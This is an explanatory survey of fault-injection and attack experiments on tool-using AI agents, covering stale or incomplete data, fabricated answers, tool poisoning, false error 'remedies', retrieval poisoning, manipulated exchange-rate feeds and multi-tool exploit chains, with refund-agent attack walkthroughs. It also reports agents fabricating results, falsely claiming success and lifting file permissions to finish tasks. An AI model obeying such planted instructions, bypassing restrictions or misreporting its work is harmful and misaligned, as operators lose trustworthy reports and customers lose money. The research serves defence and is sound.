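Signed replies and enclaves protect the traffic between an agent and its model, but they don't protect against a tool that breaks or returns false data. Researchers study how agents cope with such tools by injecting faults, which means making a working tool fail on purpose. In these experiments, agents usually notice error messages but are much worse at noticing false data, which they often pass on as fact.

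### Changing one response

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, describe a typical experiment:

1. The agent performs a task with working tools, and the program records every response.
2. The agent repeats the task. The program replays the recorded responses but changes one of them, for instance by replacing a current exchange rate with last week's. If the agent then makes a call that isn't in the recording, the call goes to the real tool.
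3. The researchers compare the two runs. Since only one response changed, it probably caused any difference.
4. They can repeat the same fault with a remedy in place to see whether the remedy works.

Software engineers already test ordinary programs this way. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in live services, to Netflix. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. An injector can also work with agents built by other people. MCP-Injector, a program described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), sits between an agent and its MCP servers, where it can alter or withhold responses.

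Agents often act differently when they repeat a task, which makes the effect of a fault hard to measure. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran the same models on the same tasks twice with no fault, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A researcher who compared one faulty run with one clean run would blame the fault for many differences that arose by chance.

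Injected faults can be loud or silent, and temporary or permanent. The best response depends on both.

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Loud** | A timeout or a locked database: try again | A removed tool or a refused permission: use another route or stop |
| **Silent** | One corrupted value: repeat the call and compare | Old or incomplete data on every call: compare with a separate source |

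### How often agents notice a fault

Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Each of 1,920 runs had either no fault or one of four: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed input or a wrong value. The first three produced an error message. To create a wrong value, the program changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field, but kept the format correct. Kraishan analysed the 1,694 runs that either had no fault or had the fault occur as planned.

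| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed the three loud faults equally often, although the faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error message than to the content of a result.

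The 58.8% figure probably flatters the agents, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked. If they raised such false alarms at the same rate when a value was wrong, the share of wrong values they really noticed would be:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 43.7%

The same correction lowers the figure for loud faults only from 91.3% to 88.1%. A language model decided whether each agent had noticed the fault, and its labels matched Kraishan's own in 85.9% of the cases both judged. It could judge only what the agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it was counted as having missed it.

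Agents did not always recover from the faults they noticed. They almost always noticed a missing tool, yet this was the only fault that clearly changed how tasks ended. They often missed wrong values, but these made little difference to the final state. Kraishan's measure covers only what the agent changed, so it does not capture errors in what the agent told the user, such as a wrong fuel level from a misread gauge.

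### Temporary and permanent errors

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, looked at the agent's final answer. They gave four agents 30 tasks that involved real files, databases and a local web server. Every task had a second route to the answer in case the first was blocked. The researchers injected nine types of fault and graded 2,100 runs as correct answers, honest failures (the agent gave no result) or fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact).

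The table shows six of the nine faults. After a temporary fault, each retry had a 50% chance of success, while permanent faults never went away.

| Fault | Type | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Loud, temporary | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Locked database | Loud, temporary | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |
| Item not found | Loud, permanent | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% |
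| Login required | Loud, permanent | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Permission denied | Loud, permanent | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Incomplete data | Silent, permanent | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |

When faults are temporary, three retries succeed at least once in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases, but the agents got the right answer only 55% to 60% of the time. They may have failed some of these tasks even with working tools, so the faults may not explain the whole gap.

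Whether a loud fault was permanent mattered less than whether the agent could find another way to do the task. Agents did about as well with a missing item as with a timeout, but they almost never got past a refused permission when the researchers blocked them from changing file permissions. Without that block, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while that of the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 0% to 4.2%. Kaynar and colleagues count changing the permissions as recovery. In a real company, though, someone may have restricted the file for a reason, and lifting the restriction to finish a task may be worse than failing it.

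### Incomplete data and fabricated answers

Incomplete data caused far more fabrication than any other fault. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate is probably too low for data that is actually incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's response contained nothing for the fault to remove or alter.

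Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated answers less often after many failed attempts than after few. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When the data was incomplete or malformed, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts bad data the first time a tool returns it.

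A control experiment tested whether the content of the response caused the fabrication. It varied only what agents received at the same point in the task. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received incomplete data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when they received a refusal. The type of response made little difference for Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a refusal.

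The models also differed a good deal:

| Model | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |

Haiku answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so success rates alone would make the two look about equally reliable. DeepSeek still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with incomplete data. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication between runs, and the model explained 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues say that the type of fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation came from something else, such as the task or chance.

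Mazumder and Lia also found that agents handled silent faults worse than loud ones. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. On average, the agents passed 92% of the scenarios with loud faults but only 47.5% of those with silent faults, where the data was old, contradictory, irrelevant or empty. The remaining scenarios contained attacks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest overall score, 105 out of 120, and Llama-3.3-70B the lowest, 77.

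Mazumder and Lia wrote all the bad-data scenarios themselves but adapted most of the loud-fault ones from another benchmark, so part of the gap may reflect how difficult they made their own. They advise readers to treat the result as a hypothesis. It does agree with Kraishan's report that agents recovered least often from silent faults in ToolMaze, a benchmark that combines loud and silent faults with temporary and permanent ones.

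### From a stale exchange rate to a wrong payment

In one of Mazumder and Lia's scenarios, agents have to give the current population of India. The tool returns the 2011 census figure, 1.21 billion, instead of a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. The only clue that the figure is out of date is a field that gives the year. Three of the five agents presented the census figure as current, and the other two gave the 2024 figure.

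The refund agent could make the same mistake with money:

1. The exchange-rate vendor's update program crashes. Its server keeps returning last month's rate of 1.28 Singapore dollars to the US dollar, although the rate is now 1.34.
2. The refund agent asks for the rate and receives "1 USD = 1.28 SGD". The text has the usual format and no error flag, so the retailer's program adds it to the model's context.
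3. The order database gives a price of 134 Singapore dollars. The model divides this by 1.28 and gets 104.69.
4. The agent requests a payment of 104.69 US dollars. The payment tool checks that the amount is a valid number below the retailer's limit, then sends the money.
5. The tool confirms a payment of 104.69. The agent tells the customer that she has received a full refund and closes the case.

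The customer has received 4.69 dollars too much, and the log shows only successful calls. The agent also has less information for spotting the error than the agents in the population test had, because the exchange-rate response has no date. The error is under 5%, whereas Kraishan changed numbers by at least 20%, so agents might notice it even less often than they noticed the errors in the experiments.

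In Kraishan's tasks, a wrong value mostly affected what the agent reported. Here the agent uses the value to calculate a payment, so a wrong value changes what the agent does. Experiments that only ask for a report may therefore understate the harm.

To catch the error, the retailer needs information from outside the feed, such as a rate from a second vendor with its own source or the amount in US dollars that the customer originally paid. Querying the same feed again would return 1.28 again. The retailer could also check the feed for internal consistency by testing whether the rate from US to Singapore dollars multiplied by the reverse rate is about 1, but a stale feed would pass because both rates would be equally old. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) examines this kind of check, which tests whether a tool's answers obey a mathematical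 rule. It can catch a database that ignores the last condition in a query, but a database that gives false answers everywhere can still obey the rule.

### When to retry, switch or stop

A random fault may not show whether an agent made a good decision, because whether retrying looks sensible depends on whether the fault happens to clear. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore decided in advance what each task would require. In some tasks, the original tool still worked, so the agent could retry. In others, they blocked one tool but left an equivalent available, so the agent had to switch. In the rest, they blocked every route, so the agent should stop and ask for help.

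The experiment covered seven models and ten sets of tasks from customer service and general tool use. Success rates were lower with faults in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The exception involved a set of only 50 tasks, where chance could explain the difference.

These tests were deliberately severe. Each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five such faults per task. The study's main model, the small Qwen3-4B, completed about 64% of retail tasks with working tools and 21.6% under these conditions. Even with a 5% chance of a fault, it completed only 53.2%.

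Unlike the agents in the other studies, Qwen3-4B did worse with loud faults than with silent ones. It completed 12.4% of tasks with timeouts, compared with 28.9% for stale data and 33.8% for false facts. The design of the test probably explains this. A loud fault stopped the tool from acting, so the agent had to retry or find another way to finish the task. A silent fault let the tool act normally and changed only the text the agent received, so an agent that ignored or didn't need that text could still complete the task. Kraishan's results fit this explanation, since wrong values also had little effect on the final state in that study. So although agents handle silent faults worse when graded on what they say, they may handle loud faults worse when graded on the actions they complete.

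Adding five alternative tools for the retail tasks raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 20.1% to 31.9% on tasks it had not trained on. These tools offered different ways to search the same data, so they could replace a blocked tool but could not correct an error in the data.

Chen and colleagues did not score cases where the agent should stop, because the benchmarks they used give no credit for stopping. The best evidence on stopping comes from experiments on how an agent finds out about an error.

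### How the wording and position of an error matter

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They showed each model a failed call and recorded its next action. When a temporary error appeared in the tool's result, as it normally would, five of the first six models tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers removed the failed call and described the error in the user's message instead, the same five nearly always took the right action. Adding a sentence of advice, such as "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed", also helped most models.

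As a side effect, removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B far less likely to stop when a permanent error left it with nothing useful to do. The model stopped in 95% of cases if the error stayed in the tool's result, but in only 2% if the researchers removed the failed call and described it in the earlier message. If they kept the failed call and added the same description in a new message, it stopped every time. Most of the other models showed little difference between these last two arrangements.

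Woo and colleagues then built the last arrangement into the program that runs the model. This raised the pass rate for loud faults on ToolMaze by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. The program had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of errors, the wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A program given the exact type of each fault did better still, by 17 to 19 points.

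The same change made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. Each one involves several user requests and is scored on the final state of the whole task, so one better decision may not change the score. The program also gave no advice about missing tools, because it could not determine which response was right.

In a small test of a coding agent, covering six tasks and two models, a data service refused access. Without the change, the agent reported the refusal in 7 of 12 runs and wrote a results file in 5, although it had received no data. With the change, it reported the refusal in every run and never wrote a results file.

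The researchers warn that advice to retry is dangerous when repeating a call could do harm, as with payments, and their program can't identify such calls. Copying an error into the user's message could also make a malicious tool more persuasive, since models may give users' messages more authority than tool results.

### Do reasoning models cope better?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they act. Kraishan compared three of them with ordinary models from the same families (Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen). The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Only the Qwen pair showed a clear difference on its own, so the result might not hold for other families.

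Kaynar and colleagues appear to have found the reverse. When they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. With incomplete data, it rose from 38% to 52%.

Both results can be true. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning, while Kraishan compared models that also differed in their training. The two studies also measured different things. A reasoning model might spot a bad tool result and work around it without telling the user, which Kraishan would count as a failure to notice. Letting an agent reason before it acts therefore seems worthwhile, but the evidence doesn't show that a reasoning model is safer than an ordinary one from the same family.

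### Faults between the agent and its model

The model's reply can also be faulty. AgentChaos, a program by Gou Tan and colleagues (2026), alters replies from the model provider before they reach the agent. It sits where a router would, although it is a test of reliability. Woo and colleagues report that it reduced the share of tasks solved on the first attempt by up to 50 percentage points. This maximum doesn't show what a typical fault would do.

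A damaged reply from the model itself could be harder to handle than a broken tool. If an exchange-rate tool fails, the model can choose another, but if the model's reply is damaged, the agent may be unable to make such choices. The program that runs the agent would then need its own rules for detecting a bad reply and requesting another.

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that tests whether someone can locate a fault from the records of a run. It contains records of 275 runs, some with faults in the model, the tools or the messages between agents.

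### Monitors, instructions and automatic retries

The simplest remedy for a temporary error is to have the agent's program repeat the call. When Mazumder and Lia tried this with Llama-3.3-70B, their weakest agent, it passed all 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3. Retrying also fixed refused permissions, but only because the test changed a single response, so the second call worked. A real refusal would usually remain. Retrying did not help with stale data, where the agent passed 4 of 10 scenarios before and 3 after, because there was no error to trigger a retry. This supports the prediction that redundancy helps more with outages than with false data.

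Instructions also helped only in some cases. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. This cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when agents were refused permission, but made little difference when data was incomplete (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). Kraishan added an instruction to check every result, and the share of wrong values that two Claude models noticed barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. In an earlier study, a short warning helped models catch silent errors, but those models only had to accept or reject a single result, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the error during a longer task.

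Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second model that gives the agent advice after an error. Before the agent can submit an answer, the monitor runs up to four checks:

1. A program looks for the answer's main figures in the tools' results. If none of them appears there, it sends the answer back.
2. If the answer contains no figures, the program asks the agent to state its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the program calculates it again from the data. This check comes before the program can reject a figure under the first check, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's result.
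4. A language model checks that the agent has answered the original question.

The agent can revise a rejected answer once. Overall, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also fabricated less, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

The monitor was weakest against incomplete data, where it reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates only after an error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. The final checks also compare the answer only with the data the agent received, so they would pass a correct sum of half a table. In the refund case, 104.69 appears in the payment confirmation, so the first check would pass that figure too.

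The monitor's advice required an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the agents it supervised. Kaynar and colleagues did not test Sonnet as the agent, so the experiment can't show whether an operator should pay for a monitor or for a better agent.

### Recovery notes and training on faults

Chen and colleagues gave the agent recovery notes that listed alternative tools, rules for retrying and stopping, and estimates of how often tasks had succeeded after each type of error. They also trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with injected faults. The results below are for 402 retail tasks outside the training set, without the five extra tools.

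| Version of Qwen3-4B | Working tools | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With recovery notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes helped far more than the training and required no change to the model, though they made each task use more text and therefore cost more. They helped mostly with loud faults such as timeouts, where they raised the success rate from 12.4% to 32.5%. After stale data, the rate rose only from 28.9% to 31.6%. When a tool returned false facts, the agent did slightly worse with the notes, but adding the training more than made up for the loss.

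The notes also depended on feedback that an operator may lack, because the program updated its estimates after each task according to whether the agent had succeeded. A benchmark includes the right answers, but a retailer that doesn't notice an overpayment would record a success. Most of the gain doesn't require this feedback, though. In a separate comparison on all 1,339 retail tasks, the success rate rose from 23.2% to 37.8% with notes that did not update, and to 41.6% with notes that did.

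Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from training in *PALADIN*. They trained models on more than 50,000 examples of agents recovering from faults, and let the agent look up similar cases in a collection of at least 55. For Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, recovery rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. The share of failures that the agent falsely presented as successes fell from 71% to about 17%. Average steps per task rose from about 2.1 to 3.2. Without the collection of cases, recovery was 61.4%, so much of the gain came from looking up advice, as it did in the tests of recovery notes.

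Chen and colleagues measured completed tasks under repeated faults, while Vuddanti and colleagues measured how many faults the agent overcame, so the difference between their results doesn't show that PALADIN's training was better. In *PALADIN*, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the answers. The trained models may have learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 rates highly, which might help less with a real payment service.

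Woo and colleagues cite one remedy that does address silent faults, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah. When a tool's result breaks a known requirement, the system adds a note to it identifying the problem and the tools that could fix it. This raised the success rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. But someone has to know the requirement in advance. Even a rule that exchange rates must be less than a day old would expose the stale rate only if the vendor supplied a truthful date.

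### What injected faults leave open

To estimate harm in service, an operator has to combine these results with the frequency of faults:

chance of a fabricated answer = chance of a fault × chance of fabrication after that fault

Kaynar and colleagues report that agents fabricated answers in 38.3% of tasks where a tool returned incomplete data. At that rate, a tool that returned incomplete data in one task out of 100 would lead to about 380 fabricated answers in 100,000 tasks. If it returned incomplete data in one task out of 10,000, there would be about 4. Operators can't learn from the experiment which of these is closer to the truth. Studies of drift in live tools provide some evidence, though they too are better at finding obvious faults than subtle ones.

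Average results also depend on the mix of faults the researchers chose. Suppose an operator's faults were 90% timeouts and 10% incomplete data. At the rates Kaynar and colleagues measured, the agent would fabricate after 17.1% of faults. If the two faults were equally common, the same agent would fabricate after 26.5%. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates for equally reliable agents.

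Most of these experiments also used small, cheap or older models. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 (with and without reasoning), two DeepSeek models and two Qwen3 models. Mazumder and Lia used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Chen and colleagues used only open models, as did Woo and colleagues. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent, and neither did Kaynar and colleagues, who used Opus 5.5 only to grade answers.

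Stronger models may handle faults better. Within the Qwen3 family, faults reduced success on one set of retail tasks by 40.4 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 15.8 for the 235-billion-parameter model, although the two models also differed in ways other than size. Size alone is unlikely to solve stale data. If an exchange rate arrives with no date and nothing to compare it with, even a model that reasons perfectly can't tell that the rate is a month old.

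## Attack experiments: hostile tools, documents and data feeds

Attacks can be more dangerous than random faults because an attacker can choose the moment, the target and the false value, and can also write instructions for the model to follow. To test agents, researchers build hostile tools, plant documents or alter data, then count how often an agent does what the attacker wanted. In three large benchmarks from 2025, this attack success rate averaged close to 40%, but it varied widely between models and between attacks.

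### A hostile tool that never runs

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts malicious instructions in a tool's description. Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions, such as "look up the order before issuing a refund", so the malicious ones don't look out of place.

Suppose the retailer connects its refund agent to a free server that formats currency amounts.

1. The description of the formatting tool includes a false rule that all refunds must go to a certain account for security checks.
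2. A customer asks for a refund. The model has read the rule, so it requests a payment to that account.
3. The retailer's own payment tool carries out the request.

The log shows one call to a trusted tool and no call to the formatting tool.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *MCPTox*, using tool lists from 45 real MCP servers. They added a poisoned tool to each list, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded which call it made. The attacker needed only to get a malicious server connected to the agent and to know which legitimate tools the agent could use.

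| What the false rule did | Average success |
|---|---|
| Changed an argument in a call the user wanted | 46.7% |
| Added a harmful call when the user asked for the poisoned tool's function | 36.7% |
| Added a harmful call when the user asked for something else | 26.7% |

Changing an argument may work best because the agent still calls the tool that the user's request requires.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Agents almost never recognised an attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the agent ignored the attacker's rule. In 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success because it was less stealthy, though an operator might well count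 it.

The position of the malicious text also matters. Wang and colleagues took instructions written for tool results in an older benchmark and put them in tool descriptions. These instructions worked on Qwen3-8B 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for those written for MCPTox. A tool result is the newest text in the context, so the model is likely to act on it. A tool description is one of many, and the model may ignore an instruction there unless the text explains when it applies. A low success rate can therefore mean that the researchers used the wrong attack for that position.

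### Replacing a tool or misdescribing it

An attacker who can change an agent's tool list may not need to persuade the model. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied WebMCP, a new protocol that lets websites offer tools directly to agents. They assumed that the attacker controlled a third-party script on the page, such as advertising code. The agents' four tasks were searching for articles, sending a sales report, paying for an online order and updating a driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and so sent data to the attacker.

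| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a false tool under the real tool's name | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Swap the real tool for a false one before its first use | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Add a tool with a misleading description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Hide the misleading instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |

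The first two rows provide little information about the models, because an agent that sees one tool with the expected name has no reason to avoid it. These attacks also usually stopped the task, so an operator would notice that something was wrong. The false tools broke the workflow at its first step, but a more careful attacker could build a false tool that also did the real tool's job.

Misleading descriptions worked less often, but the agents still completed more than 80% of their tasks. This supports the earlier objection to flow models, that some attackers want the supply line to keep running.

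A misleading description worked in 82% of runs when it appeared before the agent had handled any sensitive data, but in 28% when it appeared just before the last action.

In a separate test, Lee and colleagues changed one field of the added tool at a time. With neutral text, no agent called it. When they labelled the tool read-only, GPT-5.4 called it in 60% of runs, and the other two models called it every time. A misleading description alone also worked on Claude Opus 4.6 every time, although it had worked in only 38% of runs in the main experiment. A large gap between similar tests suggests that the exact percentages depend heavily on the set-up.

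### Tools that ask for too much or answer with orders

A hostile tool can also act through its inputs and results. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran real and malicious tools in a working environment, then checked whether the attack had changed anything, such as a file. The attacker controlled one MCP server and could plant text in outside material, but couldn't change the user's request or the model.

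| Attack | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool asks for information it doesn't need | 76.5% | 98.8% | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Result pretends to be a message from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Result reports a false error and gives a "remedy" | 39.2% | 1.3% | 65.9% | 85.3% |
| Description contains an instruction | 20.2% | 48.9% | 66.9% | 18.4% |
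| Retrieved material contains an instruction | 20.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |

Agents normally fill in a tool's input fields, which explains the first row. In the researchers' example, the field was for the name of the agent's language model. This detail is fairly harmless, so the 76.5% figure may overstate how readily agents would reveal a customer's address. But the same method could collect an address, and the call would look normal.

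An attacker can give an agent orders by presenting them as the suggested fix in a false error message. This exploits behaviour that operators want, because an agent that reads error messages and tries the suggested fixes will recover from many real faults. Agents that did this also did better in the experiments with injected faults.

An average success rate can hide a model's weak points. Across all twelve types, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 37% of the time on average, but the model resisted almost every false error and false user message while obeying nearly half of the instructions in tool descriptions. An attacker who knew this would choose the types of attack that work most often.

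Under attack, the agents completed an average of 56.5% of their tasks, and GPT-5 completed 84%. Zhang and colleagues counted a task as complete if the agent had called the legitimate tools the task required, so these figures don't show whether the final answers were correct.

### Planted documents must be found and believed

Many agents look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It typically works as follows:

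1. A program cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector q.
3. The program compares q with the vector d of each passage, often by cosine similarity, which is (q · d) / (|q| |d|). The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.
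4. The program adds the most similar passages to the model's context.

Similarity measures what a passage is about, not whether it is true. An attacker's passage must first rank high enough for the program to retrieve it, and the model must then accept it:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance that the model accepts a retrieved passage

This two-part approach comes from PoisonedRAG, an attack published in 2024. According to Dehghantanha's survey, a few planted documents can be enough to steer an answer.

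Suppose the refund agent retrieves the three passages that score highest for similarity to a question about refunds without a receipt. The best three from the real policy score 0.81, 0.74 and 0.70. An attacker plants a page written for exactly this question, which scores 0.90 and displaces the third genuine passage. A second such page would give the attacker two of the three passages the model reads. Planted pages can score higher because they address a single question, while a real policy has to cover many subjects. Even a huge collection gives little protection, since a planted page competes only with passages close to the question.

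The attacker also needs a way to get the page into the collection. Anyone can edit an open wiki or post in a forum, but adding a page to the retailer's policy folder normally requires inside access. However, if the retailer also stores old customer e-mails in the collection so that the agent can look up similar cases, any customer could add a document by sending an e-mail.

The retrieval test in MCP Security Bench mainly measures how often agents obey a poisoned document once they have retrieved it. The test placed poisoned guidelines in the agent's own workspace, so the agent did not have to find them in a large collection. The attack succeeded in 20% of cases on average, but five of the ten models never obeyed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 obeyed in 75% of cases. If the agent retrieved such a document in only half of all relevant searches, a 20% success rate would fall to 10%. The rates for individual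 models are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per model. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 30% rate would run from about 12% to 54%.

These documents contained instructions, but an attacker can also plant a false statement, such as the wrong deadline in a returns policy. Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text would not prevent it from accepting that statement, so the success rates for planted instructions may not apply to planted falsehoods.

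### False values in a data feed

An attacker who controls a data feed can manipulate an agent without inserting any instructions. For example, if the agent's task requires it to use an exchange rate, the attacker can change the result by changing the rate. Agents often missed wrong values in the experiments with injected faults, and an attacker can choose a smaller error than those tests used.

If the true rate is 1.34 Singapore dollars to the US dollar and the feed reports r, the refund agent overpays a 100-dollar refund by 100 × (1.34/r − 1). A sudden change in r might trigger an alarm, but the attacker could lower r by 1% a day. After five days, the feed would report about 1.274, and the customer would receive 105.15 dollars. A check that compares each rate with the previous day's would find only 1% changes.

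The harm depends on whether the false value sets the price of a transaction. The refund agent pays whatever amount it calculates, so a false value directly changes the payment. A trading agent, by contrast, might have to sell a share if its price falls below 45 dollars. Suppose the true price is 50, but the feed reports 44. If the agent sells at the best price on a busy exchange, it still receives about 50 and loses little beyond fees and a position it wanted to keep. If it offers the share at 44 in a private sale, the attacker can buy it and gain 6 dollars. Tests of trading agents therefore need to model the market as well as the feed.

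Zong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-SafetyBench*, tested 13 models on 245 tasks with real MCP servers, including 53 tasks in financial analysis. In one case, a user asked about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, but a poisoned tool description changed the company's stock symbol to Tesla's. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, planned the task correctly but then looked up Tesla, so it may have received genuine numbers for the wrong company.

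Attacks succeeded in 46.6% of the financial tasks on average, the highest rate of the five subjects and well above the 30.3% for web search. Zong and colleagues suggest that agents get further in financial tasks, which gives an attack more steps to interfere with. The 46.6% covers many types of attack, so it is not a success rate for false prices.

In other tests, the attacker altered messages inside the program that runs the agent, for instance by changing tool results or the user's request. These attacks succeeded 81.9% of the time. An attacker with this access already controls what the model reads, which makes the high success rate less surprising. The operator of a malicious router has roughly the same access.

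### Flaws that need more than one tool

Some attacks work only when one tool's output becomes another tool's input. Suppose the refund agent reads an order number from a customer's e-mail and passes it to the order database. If the customer writes a database command in place of the number, and neither the agent nor the database tool checks it, the database may run the command. Testing either tool alone could miss the problem, because the e-mail reader only displays text and the database tool is safe as long as it receives real order numbers.

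Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, built a program that searches for such flaws:

1. It examines each tool's code for dangerous operations that outside input can reach, such as running a command or querying a database.
2. It works backwards to find tools that could supply that input, either directly or through a stored file or database record. A language model discards combinations that make no practical sense.
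3. It writes a request that should lead the agent through the whole chain. If the agent takes another route, the program revises the request and tries again.
4. It puts test input at the start of the chain and checks whether the dangerous operation receives it. If the model refuses, the program changes the form of the input.

ChainFuzzer tested 20 popular open-source agent programs with 998 tools in total, using GPT-5.1 as the agents' model. It confirmed 365 flaws in 19 of the programs, and 302 of the flaws (83%) needed more than one tool. The first flaw in a program took an average of 19 minutes to find.

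| Dangerous operation | Triggered by a malicious user | Triggered through outside data |
|---|---|---|
| Running a command | 82 | 39 |
| Running program code | 53 | 26 |
| Contacting a network address | 44 | 53 |
| Filling in a template | 17 | 6 |
| Querying a database | 29 | 16 |
| Total | 225 | 140 |

An attacker can trigger the 140 flaws in the last column through a web page, file or record that the agent reads, so these flaws matter for dependencies. Outside data was the more common trigger only for network addresses, probably because agents often take links from the pages they visit.

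An outside attacker has less control than ChainFuzzer, which wrote both the user's request and the hostile data, and kept revising the request until the agent followed the chain. On a sample of 200 chains, agents followed the intended route 27% of the time with the first version of the request and 95% with the final one. A real attacker who plants a web page has to wait for someone to request a task that leads the agent through the right tools. The 140 software flaws are real, but some might rarely be reachable in ordinary use.

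Adding a harmless tool can therefore make an existing one dangerous by giving attackers a new way to supply its input.

### Are stronger models easier to attack?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. When they turned on reasoning in four Qwen3 models, the attack success rate rose by 22 to 35 percentage points. Among the 13 models Zong and colleagues tested, those that completed more tasks also tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57).

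Other results are less consistent. With reasoning on, fewer attacks succeeded against Qwen3-14B than against the smaller 8B model, and fewer against the 235B model than against the 32B. Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning models and others, but they compared different models. Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models, which gives better evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

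A weak model may also escape an attack only because it can't carry out the steps the attack requires. In MCP Security Bench, attacks succeeded least often against Llama-3.1-8B, at 19.7%, but the model completed only 34% of its tasks, so its low attack rate is of little use to an operator. GPT-5 completed far more tasks and still had a below-average attack success rate, so capability and resistance can improve together.

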